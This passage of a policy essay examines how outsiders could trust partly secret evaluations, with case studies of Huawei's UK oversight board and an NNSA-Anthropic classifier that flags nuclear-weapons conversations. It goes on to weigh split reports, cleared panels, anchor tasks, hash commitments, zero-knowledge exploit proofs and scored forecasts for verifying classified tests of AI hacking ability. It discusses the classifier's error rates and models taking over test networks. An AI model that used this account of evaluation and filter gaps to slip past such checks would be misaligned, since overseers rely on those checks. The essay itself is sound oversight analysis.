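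Huawei's engineering probably hadn't become much worse in two years. More likely, the center had learned to look in the right places, and the board had been too confident in 2016. Later reports became more specific:

- In 2019 the board found further significant problems, but ruled out interference by the Chinese state as their cause (Li and Soo).
- In 2020 it disclosed a flaw of "national significance" and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its planned reforms (Converge Digest).
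- In 2021 it reported considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" in software engineering and security over three years (Total Telecom).

The board could tell the public that Huawei's software was poor without publishing the details an attacker would want. It also judged the testers separately from the product. In 2020, for example, the NCSC reviewed the center's technical skill and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited its independence from Huawei's headquarters. The auditors had no major concerns, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

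Readers still couldn't check the technical findings themselves, and the later reports carried a notice that the information was exempt from Britain's freedom of information law. The best public evidence of the center's independence, stronger than the favorable audit, is that it kept reporting unfavorable findings about Huawei, which paid for it. But by then British officials also had political reasons to be wary of Huawei.

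Testing could not settle whether Beijing might one day order Huawei to sabotage a network. In July 2020, the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. It acted mainly because American sanctions would force the company to change its chip supply, which would make future equipment harder to vouch for. The center's years of work on Huawei's older products couldn't provide assurance about products that didn't yet exist.

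### A nuclear filter for Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Its experts know which questions would help someone build a bomb, but they can't publish much of that knowledge. In April 2024 they began testing in a top secret environment whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)).

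After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate conversations about building weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the launch in August 2025.

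The NNSA couldn't share all its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the filter on invented prompts. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA confirmed that the labels were right and gave feedback that Anthropic used to improve the filter.

Anthropic reports that the filter caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures reveal something about the test itself. If all the errors were missed concerning prompts, the concerning share of the test set was

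(100% − 96.2%) / (100% − 94.8%) = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%

The 300 prompts would include about 220 concerning ones and 80 harmless ones. Finding no false alarms among the 80 harmless prompts is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of the same result.

With a 1% error rate, most of the filter's flags would be false alarms in real use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear topics is harmless. If 100,000 people asked and ten of them wanted to build a weapon, the filter would flag nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 1,000 innocent ones. Anthropic found false alarms after it deployed the filter, including conversations about news from the Middle East. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

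The filter also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running and so couldn't have adjusted their prompts to suit it. This makes the result useful evidence, but it doesn't show how many dangerous conversations the filter misses.

Anthropic's announcement gives accuracy figures for the filter but no findings about how much Claude itself could help someone build a weapon. The NNSA turned some of its secret knowledge into a working safeguard without publishing its assessment of the model. A similar arrangement for hacking could make models safer but leave outsiders just as uncertain about what the models can do.

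### Why some cases earned more trust

| Case | Who held the secret | Could outsiders test the product? | Did the assurance hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | NSA and IBM | yes, from 1977 | yes for the S-boxes, but the key became too short |
| Skipjack | NSA | only from 1998 | yes for shortcuts, with a thin margin |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | NSA | yes, but they couldn't check where the points came from | no |
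| Huawei equipment | Huawei and the NCSC | only in part | the 2016 assurance gave way to warnings |
| Nuclear filter | NNSA and Anthropic | only by using Claude | unknown |

DES earned trust because cryptographers could attack the published cipher for years, and it resisted a powerful new method they discovered. The Skipjack review provided weaker grounds for trust because the reviewers had little time and relied heavily on the agency whose work they were judging. Nobody doubted that the NSA understood encryption, so the agencies' expertise doesn't explain which cases earned trust.

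Publishing an algorithm helps only if someone acts on the objections. Outsiders spotted the possible trapdoor in the Dual_EC random number generator years before the Snowden disclosures, but NIST kept the generator. A public body needs staff who can understand an objection and managers who will act on it, even when a more expert agency disagrees.

The secret holder's interests also matter. The NSA could benefit from weak encryption, so it had a motive to give NIST bad advice. The NNSA has no obvious reason to want a filter that lets bomb-makers through, so its help is easier to trust. The NSA's present role in judging AI models is harder to assess because the agency also wants to use them.

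### How hacking ability differs from a cipher

Skipjack did not change between 1993 and 1998, so outsiders could test the reviewers' conclusions on the same cipher the reviewers had seen. An AI model may be obsolete within months, and its hacking ability also depends on the scaffold and token budget. If the NSA declassified its assessment of a 2026 model five years later, we might learn something about the agency's judgment, but too late to inform the decision about releasing the model.

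A cryptographer can prove a cipher weak by breaking it, but no single test can prove it strong. Similarly, a model's failures at hacking tasks can't prove it harmless. The classified finding that most resembles the NSA's assurance about Skipjack is therefore that a model isn't dangerous. That finding is probably even harder to check, because a tester can't count a model's abilities the way a cryptographer can count the keys in an 80-bit cipher.

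Cryptographers can also publish a good cipher without weakening it. The Skipjack reviewers said this, and NIST's open competition depended on it. Evaluators can't fully copy this approach, because publishing a hacking test may help attackers or make the test less reliable for later models.

The nuclear filter would be difficult to copy too. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for bomb designs, but security professionals ask about exploits every day, so it would be much harder to separate dangerous users from legitimate ones with a hacking filter. The NSA might also reveal secrets through the warning signs it gave to companies. If it told a company to watch for questions about an obscure part of a program, the company could guess that the program had a flaw there.

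The Huawei center's work is closer to testing AI models, because the center repeatedly examined products that Huawei kept changing. But its board reported only once a year. Between April and December 2026, the best models went from sometimes taking over AISI's weakly defended network to reliably taking over Zero Energy, so readers of an annual report would have learned about most of that progress only after it was over.

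## What could let outsiders trust a partly secret result?

The Huawei board published its conclusions but kept most of the evidence secret. An agency that tests AI models could disclose more without giving away its exploits. Suppose the NSA tests a new model and decides that it is not a covered frontier model. A hospital's security chief who hears this can't tell whether the model is bad at hacking or the test was too weak to reveal its ability.

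### A public report with a secret annex

The simplest improvement is to split the report into a public part and a secret annex. The public part gives the finding, the model's version, the number of attempts, the token budget and the starting point. The annex holds the tasks, the targets and the run records. US laws often call for agency reports in this form. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees GCHQ, prints asterisks to show readers where it has removed something.

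Readers can use the public details, such as the number of attempts, to judge how much the finding would mean if it were true. A model that failed all three attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 71%. If it failed all 100 attempts, the rate is probably below 4%.

Readers still have to believe the figures, and the agency decides what goes in the annex. US rules forbid officials from classifying something just to hide a mistake, but only a person with a clearance could catch them doing it. Separating the public and secret parts takes few resources, mostly staff time, yet the NSA doesn't seem to have published a report split this way on any AI model.

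The annex would be more useful with a rule for releasing it later. American officials who classify a document must set a date or event for declassifying it. If they can't name an earlier one, the usual limit is ten years. That is far too long for an AI model, so an event would work better, such as the day a software maker fixes the flaw that a task depends on. Testers would also have a reason to be careful now if they knew outsiders would read their work within a year.

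### A cleared panel that can publish dissent

The five Skipjack reviewers showed that outsiders with clearances can study a secret and report on it within weeks. A panel for AI models would need more independence than those reviewers had. Someone other than the NSA should choose its members, and the NSA should be able to remove secrets from the panel's report but not opinions.

Agreement among reviewers means little unless they were free to disagree in public. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency whose members hold clearances, reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records in 2014, and the public learned its conclusions without seeing the secret files. Three of the board's five members concluded that the program lacked a sound legal basis, and the other two published their disagreement. The board also said it had found no case in which the program made a concrete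 difference against a threat to the United States.

A panel can confirm that competent people read the evidence and say whether it convinced them. It can't rule out that the agency withheld something or that the members share a blind spot. A panel can also lose its quorum, as the oversight board did in January 2025 when President Trump removed three of its members.

A month's review by a panel of five experts would cost only about $146,000, based on IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee. Security clearances take longer to arrange, so the government would have to appoint the panel well before it needed one. No such panel is publicly known to review the NSA's tests of AI models.

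### Shared anchor tasks

A public team and a secret team could both run the same open tasks, which would give outsiders a reference point for the secret scores. Exam boards use a similar method to compare different versions of a test.

Suppose AISI and the NSA both test a well-known model, A, on 100 open tasks, and each gets about 50 successes. The similar scores give outsiders some reason to trust the NSA's reassurance about other models, because a team that got only 20 would probably have a poor setup. The NSA then runs A on 50 secret tasks and publishes only the score. Later it tests a new model, B, on the secret tasks and decides that B is not covered.

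| | Open tasks | Secret tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 of 100 | 10 of 50 |
| Model B | about 31 of 100 (predicted) | 5 of 50 |

The prediction uses the same formula as CAISI's combined score. Model A's odds of success are 1 to 1 on the open tasks and 1 to 4 on the secret ones, so the secret tasks divide the odds by four. That makes them about 240 points harder on CAISI's scale. Model B's odds on the secret tasks are 1 to 9, so its odds on the open tasks should be four times better:

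4 × 1/9 = 4/9, a probability of 4/13 ≈ 31%

Anyone with access to B can now run the open tasks. A result near 31% would fit the NSA's score. A result of 75% would suggest that the NSA had failed to get B's best performance, that B was unusually bad at the secret tasks, or that the published score was wrong.

With so few attempts, only a large mismatch is strong evidence. A rough calculation that allows for luck in all four scores gives a 95% range of 11% to 62% for B's open score. Five attempts at every task would narrow that range to about 20% to 44%. At AISI's estimated prices for Opus 4.5, 500 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each would cost at most about $21,000, which a government can easily afford.

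The method can't show that the secret tasks measure anything important. It also assumes that one number describes a model's hacking ability, which is only roughly true, so a mismatch would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove an error. Open tasks may leak into B's training data and raise its score, so the teams would need new ones regularly. AISI and the NSA don't appear to have published such a comparison.

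### Committing to a finding in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and it is practically impossible to recover the file from the hash or to find a second file that matches it. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash of a secret document now and the document later, and anyone can check that the two match.

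When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, software makers had yet to patch more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes of documents about flaws and exploits in browsers, operating systems and other software, and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They warned in a footnote that a hash does not prove anything about what the files contain, since "they could be empty".

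The company has since built a public ledger for flaws found by any of its models. Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 hashes as of November 2. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who, to its knowledge, had fixed 629 of them. Once the disclosure period for a flaw ends, a reader can download the original document, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. The document includes a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings known when Anthropic made the hash.

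Anthropic also keeps the hashes of findings it withdraws, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Without this rule, an evaluator could commit to a thousand guesses, reveal the correct ones and delete the hashes of the rest. Readers can see how many entries Anthropic has withdrawn or never revealed, though not always why.

The ledger still requires some trust. Its "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the company calculated the hash, so a cautious reader would rely on the date of an archived copy of the page. In November, the company lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, which Garrity wrote for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined an early version. It found ten flaws that were past Anthropic's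 90-day deadline but still hidden, and a disclosure policy that seemed inconsistent about when that period ends.

Six outside security firms provide better evidence that the flaws are real. They had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic hired those firms, but the maintainers also judge whether the flaws are real, and they have no reason to spend time fixing bugs that don't exist.

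The NSA could easily use the same method. It could publish a hash of its threshold before a model arrived, and reveal the threshold once it was no longer sensitive. Outsiders would then know that the NSA hadn't changed the threshold to suit a particular company, but not whether the threshold was right. If the secret document contained only a short verdict, such as "not covered", anyone could hash that phrase and see whether it matched, so the NSA would have to add a long random number to the document before hashing it.

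### Proving that an exploit exists

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. To prove that a program has a flaw, the prover turns the claim that some input makes the program misbehave into a huge set of equations. The secret exploit is a solution to them. The two sides then follow a protocol that lets the checker confirm that the prover knows a solution without learning what it is.

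DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded early work on this through its SIEVE program. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes a team that proved it could open a smart lock without revealing how. The lock used a simple processor, and checking proofs of this kind took between 23 seconds and a little over four minutes. Longer exploits needed much larger proofs. Perez reports in *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* that an exploit of 1,000 instructions needed an 85-megabyte proof, while one of 12,000 instructions needed 1.1 gigabytes.

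Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, extended the method to ordinary software, using old flaws that developers had already fixed:

| Program | Steps executed | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video library | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

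The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, one of the most serious of the 2010s. Its proof took about a tenth of a second per step, while an ordinary processor executes a billion or more steps per second. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours. At the OpenSSL proof's speed, proving what a single processor does in that time would take about 180,000 years. Newer proof systems are much faster, but one a million times as fast would still need about two months. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore practical for single exploits but not yet for whole attacks on a network.

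These proofs also reveal more than an intelligence agency might like. The checker learns which program has the flaw, roughly what kind of flaw it is and a limit on how many steps the exploit takes. If the NSA had proved in 2015 that it could break into Windows, Microsoft would have started looking for the flaw. And the proof would not show that an AI model had found the flaw without human help, which is what an evaluator most wants to know. Showing that would require a record of the model's work, or a far larger proof that covered the model's computation.

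Google used such a proof for a real secret in March 2026. The company had designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). After talking to the US government, it published a proof that the design worked but kept the design secret. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) called this a reasonable approach to a problem with "no good precedent".

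Two and a half weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that passed Google's original checking program and appeared to describe an even better design. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the forgery exploited programming errors and involved no advance in quantum computing. Google fixed the errors, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits could find the errors only because Google had published the checking program.

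The software underneath such proofs has bugs too. Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, found 11 previously unknown flaws in five widely used systems, including some that allowed forged proofs. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 more, all since patched. Even with a sound proof system, an error in translating the program into machine code can yield a valid proof about the wrong program, as *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) demonstrates. The same paper describes a forged withdrawal in September that cost a payment system about $1.9 million. Outsiders who accept a zero-knowledge proof therefore have to trust a great deal of complicated code instead of the NSA's word.

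Google's secret also didn't last long. By early June, other researchers had openly reproduced and improved its design, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026).

### Forecasts that someone scores

An evaluator can build a public record of good judgment by predicting events that everyone will be able to see. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for each forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

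The NCSC thinks open-weight models will likely match the Astra models' attacking ability during 2027. British intelligence analysts normally use "likely" to mean a 55% to 75% probability. Assuming the NCSC meant 65%, its forecast would score (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12 if this happened and (0.65 − 0)² ≈ 0.42 if it didn't, with lower scores being better. Outsiders could learn almost nothing about the NCSC's judgment from one score, but with 50 they could start to assess it.

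The NSA could do the same without revealing any tests. For example, it might predict whether a new model will solve AISI's next range. If it kept getting such predictions right, it would show that it understands models' abilities. The forecasts should be about public tests rather than damage from attacks, because a good warning may lead people to patch their systems and prevent the damage.

Intelligence agencies can tolerate this kind of scoring. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published an analysis of more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the forecasts accurate, though slightly underconfident. Evaluators of AI models don't yet seem to score their forecasts this way. AISI was surprised by how soon models solved Zero Energy, but it hadn't published a probability that anyone could score.

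A good record is indirect evidence, since an agency that forecasts well could still mislead the public about one politically sensitive model.

### Oversight by institutions

Members of Congress can also apply public pressure. On August 4, 2026, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging the risks of AI models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Such a letter is easy to send and can expose a refusal to answer, but senators lack the staff to judge whether a cyber range is any good.

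GAO has more technical staff. For its November report on AI and cybersecurity, it held a multi-day meeting of experts from government, industry and academia. One of the report's 16 policy options was to expand environments for testing AI. GAO could audit CAISI's methods quite easily. Auditing the NSA would be harder because, under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies are to cooperate with GAO in general but withhold most information about their core intelligence work.

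The NSA's inspector general can get more access. Inspectors general investigate their own agencies, report to Congress and often publish unclassified summaries. The NSA's inspector general could check whether testers followed their own rules, kept complete records and reported failures. This would be a good check on honesty but a weaker check on the test's design, unless the office hired people who understand both hacking and AI.

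Governments can also vouch for private testers. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) describes the Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme, which the NCSC launched in November 2026. Suppliers that meet the scheme's standard can offer Britain's most critical organizations realistic simulated attacks, to test whether those organizations can prevent, detect and respond to them. Customers get some benefit from the NCSC's expertise without seeing its secrets. The scheme vouches for the supplier rather than each result, and it covers tests of organizations' defenses, not of AI models. But the NCSC could set up a similar scheme for firms that build cyber ranges or audit run records.

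In the United States, the six companies that signed the White House Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) will choose their own auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each has agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, 2026. They must have minimum standards for safety controls by the end of January, when they also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

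The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. An auditor could confirm that a company's safety controls exist and work as described, but it would need its own hackers to judge whether the company had underestimated its model's hacking ability. Companies also have a reason to avoid difficult auditors, so I expect the audits to be more useful to boards than to the public, at least at first.

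Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want testing that depends less on the companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that their October 13 letter asked the administration to make CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Energy Department federal testing sites. They also want CAISSI to lead development of measurable safety standards and hire more experts, and want testing opened to universities, independent research organizations and qualified private evaluators.

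For secret results, the laboratories are the most useful part of this proposal, because one of them could rerun an NSA test and report publicly whether it got the same result. That would be much stronger evidence than an audit, but it would also cost more, and the letter can't fund the rerun or make the NSA share its tasks.

### Speed, leaks and capture

Outside review may take longer than the government can have a covered model, which is at most 30 days. The Skipjack reviewers took 37 days from their first meeting to their report. But a panel can review the tests before any model arrives, publishing a hash takes seconds, and the public report can follow later. AISI, for example, published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after it finished testing on November 13. Outside review should delay a release only if the reviewers might change the decision, because delay also keeps the model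 from defenders.

Leaks are a more serious worry, since each extra person with access adds risk. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta cites a Reuters story about unauthorized users gaining access to Mythos in April. The NSA's tools also leaked, through the Shadow Brokers, long before anyone proposed outside auditors for AI. The risk depends on what the outsiders get. Auditors who read run records in a secure room don't need the model, and people who check a hash, an anchor score or a forecast don't need any secrets. Only a full rerun requires both the model and the tasks, so it makes sense to reserve reruns for the most important findings.

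The hardest problem is capture, in which reviewers start to serve the people they are supposed to check. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. According to Johnson, METR could publish some of its findings, but nondisclosure agreements restricted what it could say about the rest. Public funding would make testers less dependent on the companies, and so would requiring a public body to assign them.

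Neither would free a reviewer from government pressure. A cleared panelist who embarrasses the NSA may worry about losing the clearance and other work that depends on it. Fixed terms and giving an agency other than the NSA control over the panel's clearances would help. Anchor tasks have an advantage here because a university can run them on any model it has access to and publish the result without asking the NSA.
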